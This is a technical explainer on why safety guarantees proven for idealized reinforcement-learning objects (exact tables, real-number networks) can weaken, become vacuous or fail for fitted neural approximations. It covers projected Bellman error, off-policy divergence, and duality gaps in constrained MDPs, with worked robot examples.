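# Safety guarantees that hold for idealized objects but not for fitted approximations

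## What a safety guarantee is about, and what changes when the object is fitted

A safety guarantee in machine learning is a mathematical proof that a system will stay within a stated limit, for example that a drone will not touch an obstacle or that the expected cost of running a controller will stay under a budget. Researchers look for proofs because even long testing cannot rule out remaining failures. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recall that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes several research programs that aim to build systems that provably meet their specifications, or meet them with a provable probability.

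Most such theorems concern an idealized object that is easy to reason about, such as the exact solution of an optimization problem, a table with one entry per situation, or a neural network computed in real numbers. Engineers build and run a fitted approximation, now usually a neural network whose parameters a training algorithm has adjusted to data. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which trains agents under hard safety limits, starts with an idealized update that has a proof, then makes a series of approximations so that a computer can carry it out. *SB-TRPO* notes that most methods of its kind do the same.

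### The conditional form

Every guarantee is a conditional: if object X meets conditions C, then X has property S. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024), X is a neural-network controller coupled to a model of how a car or drone moves. C requires that this model is also a neural network, that the verifier has the exact model, and that the run begins in a given set of starting states. S is that the vehicle stays in safe states for the first K steps, for instance the 50 steps a drone needs to get through a field of obstacles. The proof does not cover later steps or a drone whose motion differs from the model.

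Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general scheme with the same dependence. A world model describes what the system's actions do, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They answer the objection that no world model will be accurate enough by saying that any argument for safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model just lets people inspect those beliefs.

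If a fitted approximation X′ replaces X, or a condition in C is false, the conditional remains true but no longer gives any information about the system that runs. S may still hold of X′, but we need a new reason to believe it does. Wu and colleagues think this is the usual situation. They say most leading methods for learning safe control offer either empirical evaluation alone or proofs that hold only in the limit or under idealized assumptions that fail in practice.

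### The vocabulary of the theorems

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting. At each step it observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For example, a warehouse robot might have 1,000 floor positions as its states and four possible moves as its actions.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. For example, a robot's policy at the loading dock might be to go left with probability 0.9 and wait with probability 0.1. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. The *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts as about 0.37. The weights of all future steps add up to 1/(1−γ), here 100, which acts as the effective horizon. The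 *value function* of a policy gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state. A robot that earns 1 at every step forever therefore has a value of 100 in every state. The *action-value function*, usually written Q, gives the same sum when the first action is fixed as well as the state.

Researchers most often formalize safety with a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). Each step may produce costs as well as rewards, and the task is to find the policy π that maximizes expected discounted reward J(π) while keeping each expected discounted cost J_C(π) at or below a limit d. For example, the robot should deliver as many parcels as it can while keeping its expected discounted count of near-collisions at or below 25.

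A representation is *tabular* if it has a separate, freely adjustable entry for every state and action. The robot's table has 4,000 entries, and changing one does not affect the other 3,999. A table for images or text would need more entries than anyone could store or fill, so practitioners use a model with far fewer parameters than states, in which one adjustment changes the output in many states. The *function class* is the set of everything such a model can represent. For example, all straight lines a + bs form a function class. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) gives the example of all policies that a certain deep network architecture can express.

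A target is *realizable* if it lies in the function class. Suppose the class is all linear functions of the state s. If the true values in states 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 3 and 5, the line 1 + 2s represents them exactly. If they are 0, 1 and 4, no line fits them exactly, and the problem is *misspecified*. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) calls realizability a strong assumption and warns that applying theorems for linear models to the features of an arbitrary deep network can produce misleading confidence.

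*Projection* replaces a target with the closest member of the class. For the values 0, 1 and 4, with the three states weighted equally and distance measured by squared error, the closest line is 2s − 1/3, which is off by 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. More data will not remove these errors. The closest line also depends on the weights. If nearly all the weight is on states 0 and 1, it is very nearly s, which is almost exact in those states but off by about 2 in state 2. In practice, the weights come from the training distribution. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) note in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary least-squares fitting with unlimited data is exactly a projection weighted by that distribution. Algorithms that learn values project repeatedly, each time starting from the last projected estimate, so the errors can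 build up.

### Four sources of difference

Limited capacity is only one reason why the fitted object differs from the ideal one. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, set out the standard accounting for a trained network, which has three entries. Approximation error is the gap between the best predictor of any kind and the best one in the function class. Statistical error comes from limited data: it is the largest difference, over the whole class, between a function's loss on the sample and its loss on the population. Optimization error is the amount by which the output of the training algorithm falls short of the best possible fit to the sample. The expected loss of the trained network then exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

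approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimization error.

The factor 2 comes from switching between population and sample averages twice, once for the trained network and once for the function it is compared with. A bigger network reduces the approximation error but tends to raise the statistical error unless something else limits it. More data does not reduce the approximation error of a network that is too small.

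Theorists often assume that the optimization error is zero. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) credits Bousquet and Bottou (2008) with pointing out that including this error as an explicit term lets the theory cover algorithms that optimize only approximately. Two of the three styles of analysis that Jiao and colleagues compare still assume that training finds the exact minimum. A theorem about "the trained network" can therefore be about an idealized object, the network that perfect training would have found.

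This accounting leaves out finite-precision arithmetic. Computers round, so the result of a sum depends on its order and on the number format. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use this example to distinguish the network as a function on the real numbers from the network as run on a particular chip and software library. A verifier can correctly bound the output of the first and still fail to bound the output of the second.

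Recent work on language models suggests that tiny rounding errors can have large effects on training. Reinforcement learning for these models commonly uses two programs, one that generates responses quickly and another that recomputes their probabilities and updates the weights. With the same weights, the two programs should be the same policy. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, the two programs assign different probabilities to the same tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), and that the most likely next token sometimes changes. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, trained four Qwen models with the default 16-bit arithmetic, and in all four, accuracy rose and then collapsed. They then kept some intermediate results in 32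 bits, in the small part of the training computation that encodes word positions, so that rounding happened at the same places as in the generating program. With this change, none of the four collapsed, although small numerical differences between the programs remained.

These experiments measured training stability and scores on mathematics problems, and involved no safety limit. They are relevant to guarantees because they break a condition of the basic policy-gradient formula. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the formula holds only when the policy that generated the responses is the same one whose gradient is being computed. Rounding alone makes this condition, which is part of C, false.

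### Two failures of another kind

Some safety failures, such as those caused by a wrongly written goal, would occur even if the deployed system were the idealized object itself. A CMDP limits expected cost, so a policy with a cost of 0 in 99 runs and 2,500 in the hundredth averages 25 and exactly meets the robot's limit. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes the expected-cost limit from the stronger demand of safety at every time step, and from a limit on the probability of ever leaving the safe set. If the warehouse owner wanted no crashes, an exact solution of the CMDP would still fall short, and a better network would not help.

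The other is a change in the world after training. For example, someone moves the warehouse shelves, or people begin to walk differently around the robots. Dalrymple and colleagues think that developers should assume such shifts will happen, since powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. A guarantee about the old warehouse then has a false condition in C, even if nothing was approximated.

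One kind of shift does count as an approximation problem, though it is easy to confuse with a change in the world. A new policy visits different states from the policy that gathered the training data, even in a warehouse where nothing has moved. An exact table would still be right in those states, but a fitted function may be wrong because the fitting procedure gave them little weight.

### Average error and worst-case error

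Suppose a fitted value function for the robot is exactly right in 999 of 1,000 states and off by 10 in the other. Its average error is 0.01, but its worst-case error is 10. Someone who checks the fit at a randomly chosen state will almost always find no error.

But a policy's actions influence which states it visits. If the error makes the bad state look 10 points more valuable than it is, a policy that maximizes estimated value will move toward it, and if the error makes a dangerous state look safe, a limit on estimated cost will not keep the policy out. A policy that spends all its time in the bad state has an average error of 10, because it visits that state 1,000 times as often as the uniform check did, and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, similarly concludes that predictive accuracy does not establish the safety of learned models that predict the consequences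 of actions.

Amortila and colleagues show that ordinary fitting can fail in this way even when the function class contains a good predictor. They assume that some function in the class has error at most ε everywhere, and that deployment visits no input more than C times as often as training did. Even with unlimited data, least squares can pick a function whose squared error in deployment is nearly C·ε². Their example uses a class of only two functions. One has small errors on all inputs, while the other is exact on almost all inputs and has all its error in the region that deployment will visit. Both fit the training data equally well. The amplification comes from using least squares. A modified procedure in the same paper compares candidate functions only where they disagree noticeably, and its squared error is on the order of ε².

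Trained networks do behave like this in simple cases. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, fitted a network to 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. The average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. They also proved that the number of samples any algorithm needs to guarantee a small worst-case error, for every target in a class of networks, grows exponentially with the number of inputs and with depth. For 15 inputs, seven layers and modest weights, this number exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, whereas a small average error needs only polynomially many samples. The target in this theorem is itself a network in the class, so a network can represent it exactly, and the difficulty comes entirely from the amount of data needed. Prior knowledge about the target, for instance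 that it is close to a polynomial, can make worst-case accuracy feasible.

### Four fates of a guarantee

When a fitted approximation replaces the idealized object, a guarantee can *survive with a safety margin*. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the estimated cost is within 3 of the true cost for every policy. Requiring an estimated cost of at most 22 then keeps the true cost at or below 25, so the original guarantee still holds. The margin can reduce performance, because a policy with a true cost of 20 may have an estimate of 23 and be ruled out. If the estimate were within 3 only on average, rather than for every policy, the margin would have to be at least as large as the largest error, because optimization favors policies whose costs the estimate understates.

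A guarantee can also *degrade by a bounded amount*. Capping the estimated cost at 25 instead of 22 keeps the true cost at or below 28, so the limit may be exceeded, but only by a known amount. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, if a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the specification holds with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that lower bound is 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. In learning theory, such losses appear as an explicit misspecification term, as in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), whose bounds assume that the error is controlled at every point.

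If the error term grows large enough, the bound becomes *vacuous*, meaning that it permits every possible outcome. For example, if the cost estimate were accurate only to within 80 and no policy could cost more than 100, enforcing a limit of 25 would guarantee only that the cost is at most 105. In real bounds, even a small error can be enough. For a common value-learning method, Jiao and colleagues give a bound on the loss in value that multiplies the fitting error by at least 2γ/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, values range from 0 to 100 and the multiplier is 19,800, so a fitting error of about 0.005 already permits a loss of 100. Poor data can also make a bound vacuous. Steier describes a problem with just five features in which the best policy visits some states 10,000 times as often as they appear in the data.

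Finally, a guarantee can *fail outright*, meaning that it is false for the fitted object. Suppose that the robot's network cannot tell two junctions apart, and that only a left turn is safe at one and only a right turn at the other. Whatever probability the network gives to turning left, its chances of a crash at the two junctions add up to 1. No policy in its function class is therefore perfectly safe, although a table could represent one that is. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) proves that two classical algorithms, Policy Search by Dynamic Programming and Conservative Policy Iteration, fail without a condition called policy completeness, which requires, roughly, that the class also contain an improved version of each of its policies. The guarantee that fails in that paper is of near-optimal reward rather than safety.

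The last two cases call for different responses. A system with a vacuous bound may still be safe, and statistical tests of the trained policy can sometimes show that it is. At the robot's two junctions, more testing would only confirm the crashes, and the remedy is to use a different function class.

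## How projection error grows in learned value functions

An agent that must keep its expected cost under a limit needs to estimate that cost. It usually learns the estimate the same way it learns a value function for reward, with each step's cost in place of the reward, so this section applies to both reward and cost estimates.

### Exact updates and projected updates

The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The *Bellman operator* T of a policy turns this condition into an update. It takes any guess V and returns the function

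(TV)(s) = r(s) + γ E[V(s′)],

where r(s) is the expected reward in state s and s′ is the state that follows. The policy's true value function is the only function that T leaves unchanged, which makes it the *fixed point* of T.

When values are stored in a table, repeated updates converge to the fixed point from any starting guess. If two guesses V and W differ by at most 10 in every state, the updated guesses TV and TW differ by at most 10γ. This is because the rewards cancel in TV − TW, leaving γ times an average of V − W over the possible next states, and that average also lies between −10 and 10. An operator that shrinks distances in this way is a *contraction*. If W is the true value function, which the update leaves unchanged, the worst-case error of V after k updates is at most γᵏ times the original error. At γ = 0.99, an error of 100 falls below 1 within 459 updates. The same proof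 works for the operator that takes the best action in each state, because a maximum never changes by more than the largest change among its entries.

A model with fewer parameters than states usually cannot store TV, so the algorithm stores ΠTV, where Π is the projection onto the function class. If the process converges, its limit solves the *projected Bellman equation*, V = ΠTV.

The proof fails at the projection Π because it needs the worst-case distance to shrink, and least-squares projection can increase that distance. Suppose a model with a single adjustable weight w describes state A by the feature 1 and state B by the feature 2, so it estimates their values as w and 2w. If the targets are 1 in both states and both states count equally, the best fit is w = 0.6, which gives values of 0.6 and 1.2. If the targets are 0 in both states, w = 0 fits them exactly. The largest difference between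 the two sets of targets is 1, but projection increases it to 1.2. An update that shrinks distances by a factor of γ, followed by a projection that can stretch them by a factor of 1.2, is therefore not guaranteed to shrink distances when γ exceeds about 0.83.

In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) repaired the argument for linear models by changing how distance is measured. They weight the squared error in each state by how often the policy visits that state in the long run. A least-squares projection with the same weights never increases this distance, for the same reason that a leg of a right triangle is never longer than the hypotenuse. T shrinks the distance too. Another step of the process leaves the long-run frequencies unchanged, so averaging over next states cannot increase the distance, and discounting then multiplies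 it by γ. ΠT is therefore a contraction by γ and has a single fixed point.

The size of the error then follows from Pythagoras. Let e be the distance from the fixed point to the true value function, and p the projection error. The true function, its projection and the fixed point form a right-angled triangle with hypotenuse e. One leg is p. The other leg joins the results of applying ΠT to the true function and to the fixed point, so it is at most γe. Hence e² ≤ p² + γ²e², or

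e ≤ p / √(1−γ²).

At γ = 0.99 the factor is about 7.1. The theorem as originally stated has a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at the same γ. A footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with the smaller factor.

Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright (2020) proved in *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations* that no method can avoid this factor in the worst case when there are far fewer samples than states, as is usual with images or text. With far more samples than states, one can estimate the whole process, solve it, and project only the final answer, and the factor then approaches 1. However, that much data is also enough to estimate each state's value separately in a table, without projection.

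Relying less on the model's own estimates also reduces the factor. Temporal-difference learning, which Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analyze, has a setting λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the target is one observed reward plus the current estimate for the next state, and at λ = 1 it consists only of observed rewards. Their improved bound gives a factor of about 2.4 at λ = 0.9 and exactly 1 at λ = 1. Practitioners still often choose smaller values of λ because learning tends to be faster.

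Most current systems do not meet the conditions of these results. The policy must stay fixed, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy say their analysis does not cover an agent that changes its policy as its estimates change. The model must also be linear. For a three-state process, they constructed a nonlinear model whose representable functions form a spiral, and its estimates diverge even though the data come from the policy being evaluated. They call the example contrived and leave open whether a neural network could behave the same way.

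### Data from another policy

The condition on the data matters most for safety, since engineers often want to know what a new policy would cost before they let it run. Suppose that a robot shuttles between A and B and that every reward is zero. The true value of both states is 0, and w = 0 represents it exactly. After each transition, temporal-difference learning with λ = 0 moves the estimate for the state just left toward its target, with a step size α. For the move from A to B, the target is γ·2w and the current estimate is w, so the new weight is

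w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ−1)] w.

If the algorithm updates on this transition only, w grows without limit whenever γ is above 1/2. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so a weight of 1 grows to about 11,500 after 100 updates. Every increase at A raises the estimate at B by twice as much, so the target moves away faster than A's estimate approaches it. In a table, raising the entry for A would not change the entry for B, and A's entry would soon catch up with its target.

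On its own trajectory, the robot makes a return trip for every outward trip. An update on the move from B to A multiplies w by 1 − α(4−2γ), or 0.798, and the two updates together multiply it by 0.876, so w goes to zero. In a mixed data set with small steps, the weight grows if more than (4−2γ)/3 of the transitions, about 67%, start at A, so mildly unbalanced data are enough to make it grow. The threshold is the same if the algorithm refits completely to each new set of targets. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved more generally that for any fixed sampling distribution over at least two states, there is a process with zero costs and a linear model for which the expected weight diverges.

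Researchers call the combination of function approximation, learning from one's own estimates and data from another policy the *deadly triad*. Divergence is easy to notice, but data just on the safe side of the threshold can produce a stable answer that is badly wrong. If the rewards change so that the true values are 1.1 at A and 2 at B, w = 1 nearly fits them. When half the transitions start at A, the projected Bellman equation gives w = 0.91, and the root-mean-square error is about three times the projection error, well within the factor of 7.1. When 67.3% start at A, it gives w = 3.55, so the estimates are 3.55 and 7.11 and the error is more than fifty times the projection error. The training curve would not show this error because the algorithm still converges.

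### From fitting error to lost reward

An agent that is trying to improve its policy uses the update that assumes the best action in each state. Its policy changes as it learns, and no single distribution of visited states fits every policy along the way. The classical analysis therefore goes back to measuring the largest error over all states. Suppose each refit is within ε of the exact update in every state. The exact update multiplies the old error by at most the discount factor γ, and the refit adds at most ε, so the error of the estimated values settles at or below ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1−γ), or 100ε when γ = 0.99.

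The agent then chooses the action with the highest immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. If that estimate is 100ε too high for one action and 100ε too low for a better one, choosing the wrong action can lose 2γ × 100ε = 198ε. The agent can make the same kind of mistake at every step, and summing over the discounted future multiplies the loss by another 1/(1−γ). The policy can therefore fall short of the best one by up to

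2γε / (1−γ)²,

which is 19,800ε. This is the multiplier behind the vacuous bound from Jiao and colleagues. It depends heavily on the horizon. At γ = 0.9 it is only 180, but a crash a hundred steps away then counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of a crash now.

The bound is hard to use even where the multiplier is tolerable, because almost nobody knows ε. Measuring it would require comparing the refit with the exact update in every state, and fitted models are used where visiting every state is impractical. Training measures the error only on sampled states, and Berner and colleagues' result about sample sizes shows that this may be a poor guide to the largest error. ε must also bound the error at every iteration, including for targets that nobody can list before training begins.

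Some theorems replace ε with an average error. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) explain in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that these results need a bounded *concentrability coefficient*, which limits how much more often any relevant policy visits a state than that state appears in the training data. They call the assumption that the coefficient is finite "quite limiting".

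The error ε can be positive even when the function class contains the true optimal values. The optimal value function is its own exact update, so its error is zero. But the algorithm starts from a different function, and the exact updates of the functions it passes through may lie outside the class. In the shuttle with zero rewards, the class contains the true values. At w = 1, the estimates are 1 for A and 2 for B, and the exact update changes them to 1.98 and 0.99. Every function in the class gives B twice the value of A, so none matches this update. With equal weights, the best fit misses by about 1.19 at A and 0.59 at B.

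Every such error would be zero if the class were *Bellman complete*, meaning that it contains the exact update of every function in it. Realizability requires only that the class contain the true value function. Enlarging a class can break completeness, because the updates of the added functions must also be in the class. For example, the class whose only member is w = 0 is complete, but allowing other weights makes it incomplete. A bigger network can therefore approximate the true values more closely without necessarily reducing the error of individual updates.

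### Amplification that no algorithm avoids

Several lower bounds show that part of the amplification is inherent in the problem, so crude algorithms or crude proofs cannot fully explain the large multipliers above.

Du and colleagues consider tasks of H steps and models that are linear in d given features. They assume the features can approximate the action values of every policy with a worst-case error on the order of √(H/d). If H is 100 and d is 10,000, that error is about 0.1, ignoring constants, on a scale where the total reward is at most 1. Even under this assumption, for some tasks any algorithm needs exponentially many trials in H to find a near-optimal policy. These tasks are deterministic and the result of every action is known in advance, so the difficulty comes entirely from the unknown rewards. A polynomial number of trials is enough if the features fit the action values perfectly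 and a simulator can be started in any state. A similar exponential lower bound applies when a linear rule represents the optimal policy perfectly and separates the best action from the others by a margin.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, isolated the cause in a problem with a single decision. An agent must find a good action among very many, and the rewards are within ε of a linear function of d features. When d is large, the feature space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, so each action can have its own direction as its features. For any chosen action, some linear function then equals 1 at that action and is within ε of 0 at all the others. Any one of the actions could therefore have reward 1 while the rest have reward 0. Trying an action with reward 0 rules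 out only that action, so the agent has to try about half of them on average.

The difficulty goes away if the agent accepts a larger error. It can always get within roughly ε√d of the best reward, where d is the number of features, by trying a small set of well-spread actions and fitting a line. According to Lattimore and colleagues' theorems, with 1,001 features, finding an action within 2ε of the best can take 19 trillion trials for some sets of features, whereas getting within 92ε never takes more than about 8,000. For sequential tasks with a simulator that can start anywhere, their method finds a policy whose loss is on the order of ε√d/(1−γ)², which still includes the square of the effective horizon but adds a factor for the number of features.

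Both of these results limit what an agent can learn from a reasonable number of trials. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, removed that limit by assuming unlimited data. They study the *approximation factor*, the learner's error divided by the error of the best function in the class. In ordinary regression, measured on the training distribution, the best possible factor is 1. For estimating a policy's values from other data, it depends on what the data cover:

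- If the data include every state and the learner can tell all states apart, the factor is 1, since the learner can reconstruct the process completely.
- If the data include every state but the learner sees only the features, so that different states may look alike, the best possible worst-case factor is 2/(1−γ), or 200 at γ = 0.99.
- If the data miss some states, no finite factor holds in general, even when the function class contains the true values.

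The worst-case factor of 200 applies when a network cannot distinguish certain states, however much data it gets. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári also show that solving the projected Bellman equation directly is, up to constants, as good as any method when the data come from an arbitrary distribution. The near-singular equation that turned a weight of 1 into 3.55 therefore arises because the data do not determine the answer well, and for many such problems no better estimator exists.

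### Bounds under extra structure

These lower bounds concern the worst problem in a broad family, so assumptions that exclude the bad cases can restore useful bounds. The usual assumptions are completeness and good coverage, but Mou (2026), in *Continuous-time reinforcement learning*, notes that both are often hard to check or enforce. For systems that move continuously under random disturbances, he replaces them with a physical condition that the noise must push the state in every direction with at least some minimum strength. This noise smooths the value function, so nearby states have similar values. Mou measures error in the function's slope as well as its height, and under this measure the Bellman updates behave well enough for fitting. The final error depends on the function classes' best approximation error and complexity, the number of iterations and the length of the time step, much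 as in ordinary regression. A drone in gusty air might roughly meet the noise condition, but a program that edits files would not, because its state changes in jumps and without noise.

Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, changed the algorithm instead, for an agent that prepares for the worst case within a set of possible changes to the environment. The agent holds its target fixed for a block of updates and fits the model to that target before computing a new one. Because the target does not move during the fit, they can use the contraction of the exact operator in their proof and treat each imperfect fit as an added error. Their bound limits the worst-case error for every discount factor below 1. It applies to linear models trained on a single long trajectory that keeps visiting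 all parts of the state space.

The bound holds only up to the approximation errors of the function classes, so how useful it is depends on how well the model fits each successive target. Freezing the target does not solve the problem by itself, because in the shuttle example with data from A alone, every complete refit multiplies the weight by 2γ. Mandal and colleagues also trained a neural network to swing up a pendulum, an experiment they say the theory does not cover.

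Expected cost can hide rare disasters. *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (Mirza, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) studies a criterion that gives them more weight. It averages exp(α × total cost), where α sets the aversion to risk, then takes the logarithm and divides by α. Applied to a single run, this calculation gives about 2,040 at α = 0.01 for the earlier policy, which meets the limit of 25 on average but has a cost of 2,500 in one run out of 100. The paper shows how a linear model's projection error contributes to the error in the long-run version of this cost. The proof measures distance by the ratios between estimates because the Bellman equation for this criterion multiplies where the ordinary one adds. It explicitly assumes conditions that keep the quantities positive and make the process mix, meaning that the starting state eventually stops affecting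 its behavior.

### Cost estimates and rare dangerous states

Checking a given policy against a cost limit is easier than finding the best policy, because it doesn't involve choosing actions from wrong estimates. If every refit of the cost function is within ε of the exact update in every state, the estimated cost is within ε/(1−γ) of the true cost. With γ = 0.99, that is 100ε, compared with 19,800ε when finding the best policy. A safety margin of that smaller size restores the guarantee. But for the warehouse robot with a limit of 25, a worst-case fitting error of 0.25 per update requires a margin of 25, so only policies with an estimated cost of zero are allowed.

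The on-policy result has a much smaller factor, but it limits only the average error. Suppose the projection error is 0.1 and the factor is 7.1, so the root-mean-square error of the cost estimate is at most 0.71. If a state takes up one step in 10,000, its squared error has a weight of only one ten-thousandth in the mean, so the bound allows an error of up to 71 in that state. The robot could estimate a cost of 5 at a rarely visited blind corner where the true expected cost is 76, and the bound would still hold. Lattimore and colleagues point out the same difference in their setting, where the √d amplification applies to the largest error but not to the average error over inputs drawn from a fixed distribution.

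A limit on expected cost from the usual starting point may still hold despite this error, since the robot rarely reaches the corner. A safety filter that uses the estimate in each state would be unreliable, because the corner is where the filter has to be right.

Data tend to be scarcest in the most dangerous states, because people who collect data with a physical robot avoid crashes, and a cautious policy avoids the states that lead to them. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári give a two-state example of this problem. All the data come from one state, which has zero immediate reward and leads to a second state that the data never include. The model can represent the value of the observed state exactly, but that value depends on the reward in the unseen state. If the unseen state is a collision and its reward is a penalty, the data are the same whether the penalty is zero or the largest the problem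 allows. No estimator can tell these cases apart, even with more data from the cautious policy.

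## Putting a price on violations: the duality gap in control and in language models

Most training algorithms maximize a single number, so they cannot directly handle a reward and a separate cost limit. Lagrangian methods combine the two by charging for violations. In the notation of the CMDP, they pick a price λ ≥ 0, also called a multiplier, and look for the policy that maximizes the score

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

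An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this, because it only has to subtract λ times the cost from the reward at each step. A second loop raises λ when the policy's cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Methods that update the policy and λ together are called *primal-dual*.

Suppose the warehouse robot passes two junctions on its way out of the loading dock. Two left turns lead to a short, crowded route, where it delivers 100 parcels and has 50 near-collisions. Two right turns lead to a long, empty route, where it delivers 60 parcels and has no near-collisions. One turn each way leads to a dead end, where it delivers no parcels and has no near-collisions. All totals are expected and discounted, and the limit is 25 near-collisions.

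At price λ, the crowded route scores 100 − 25λ and the empty route scores 60 + 25λ. The *dual function* D(λ) is the highest score that any policy reaches at that price. It is never below the best reward available within the limit, because a policy within the limit always scores at least its reward. The *dual value* is the lowest value of D over all prices, and the *duality gap* is the dual value minus the best reward within the limit.

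In the example, D is lowest at λ = 0.8, where both routes score 80. A robot that takes the crowded route in half of its runs averages 80 parcels and 25 near-collisions, so the gap is zero. If it had to take the same route every time, it could deliver only 60 parcels within the limit, and the gap would be 20.

Finding the best price λ is easy if D can be computed. Each policy's score is linear in λ, and D is the maximum of these scores, so it is convex and simple downhill steps reach its lowest point. The number of prices to find equals the number of limits, regardless of the policy's size. The open question is whether this lowest point is related to the solution of the original problem.

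### Why the gap is zero for unrestricted policies

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for every CMDP with bounded rewards and costs in which some policy stays strictly within all the limits. This is surprising because reward is not a concave function of the action probabilities. For example, if the robot averages its two good policies state by state, it turns left with probability 1/2 at every junction. It then reaches the dead end half the time and delivers 40 parcels on average instead of 80.

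The proof gets around this by describing a policy by where it goes. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends taking action a in state s:

ρ(s, a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The expected discounted reward is the sum of r(s, a) ρ(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1−γ. Reward and cost are therefore both linear in ρ.

The set of all occupancy measures is also convex, a result that Paternain and colleagues take from a 1988 paper by Vivek Borkar. The average of two policies' occupancy measures is itself the measure of some policy. In each state, that policy chooses an action with probability equal to the averaged share of that state and action together, divided by the averaged share of the state. If one policy visits a junction nine times as often as the other, the mixed policy acts like the more frequent visitor there 90% of the time. For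 the robot, the equal mixture turns left with probability 1/2 at the first junction and then repeats whichever turn it made. A table can store this policy because left and right turns lead to different second junctions.

The curve of best achievable reward against cost limit is concave. An equal mixture of the best policies for two limits has the average of their costs and the average of their rewards, so the best reward at the average limit is at least the average of the two best rewards. The same holds for unequal mixtures. Because the curve is concave, some straight line touches it at the actual limit d and never falls below it. The slope of this line is the right price, and its height at d is the dual value, which therefore equals the best reward. In the robot's case, the curve rises in a straight line from 60 parcels at a limit of 0 to 100 at a limit of 50, with a slope of 0.8.

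### Where the proof fails for a network

The proof needs the mixed policy to be available. A fixed network class may contain both of the original policies but not their mixture.

Suppose again that the robot's network cannot tell the junctions apart, so it turns left with the same probability p at all of them. The robot then delivers 100p² + 60(1−p)² parcels and has 50p² near-collisions. The limit requires p to be at most about 0.71, and the best choice in that range is p = 0, which delivers 60 parcels. The dual value is still 80, so the gap is 20.

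At the price of 0.8, the network settings p = 0 and p = 1 tie for the highest score. The first is safe but slow, and the second has 50 near-collisions, twice the limit. A training algorithm that maximizes the score could return either one. The network's dual value equals the ideal reward of 80, but no network policy within the limit comes close to that reward.

The dual value doesn't reflect this because a mixture never scores higher than its best component, so D is the same function whether or not we allow mixtures of networks. The operator could mix the networks by storing both and flipping a coin before each run, which would bring the expected number of near-collisions down to 25. In half of the runs, however, the robot would be on the crowded route with an expected 50 near-collisions, as it would under the ideal table policy.

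### The bound for nearly universal policies

Paternain and colleagues extend their theorem to classes that can nearly represent every policy. They call a class *ε-universal* if, for every policy π, it contains a policy whose action probabilities differ from π's by at most ε in every state, adding up the differences over all actions. The largest possible difference is 2. Let P* be the best reward over all policies within the limits, and let D*_θ be the dual value for the network class. Their theorem gives

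P* ≥ D*_θ ≥ P* − (B₀ + B‖λ‖₁) ε/(1−γ),

where B₀ and B bound the reward and the constraint signals in a single step, and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the best prices for a slightly stricter version of the problem. The prices appear because the score multiplies any error in cost by λ. If the stricter problem has no solution, the prices are infinite and the bound holds trivially.

The proof first bounds how far small differences in action probabilities can shift the occupancy measure. Each time step adds at most ε to the difference between the two policies' state-action distributions, so the difference at time t is at most (t+1)ε, counting from t = 0. Averaging these bounds with discounting limits the difference between the occupancy measures to ε/(1−γ).

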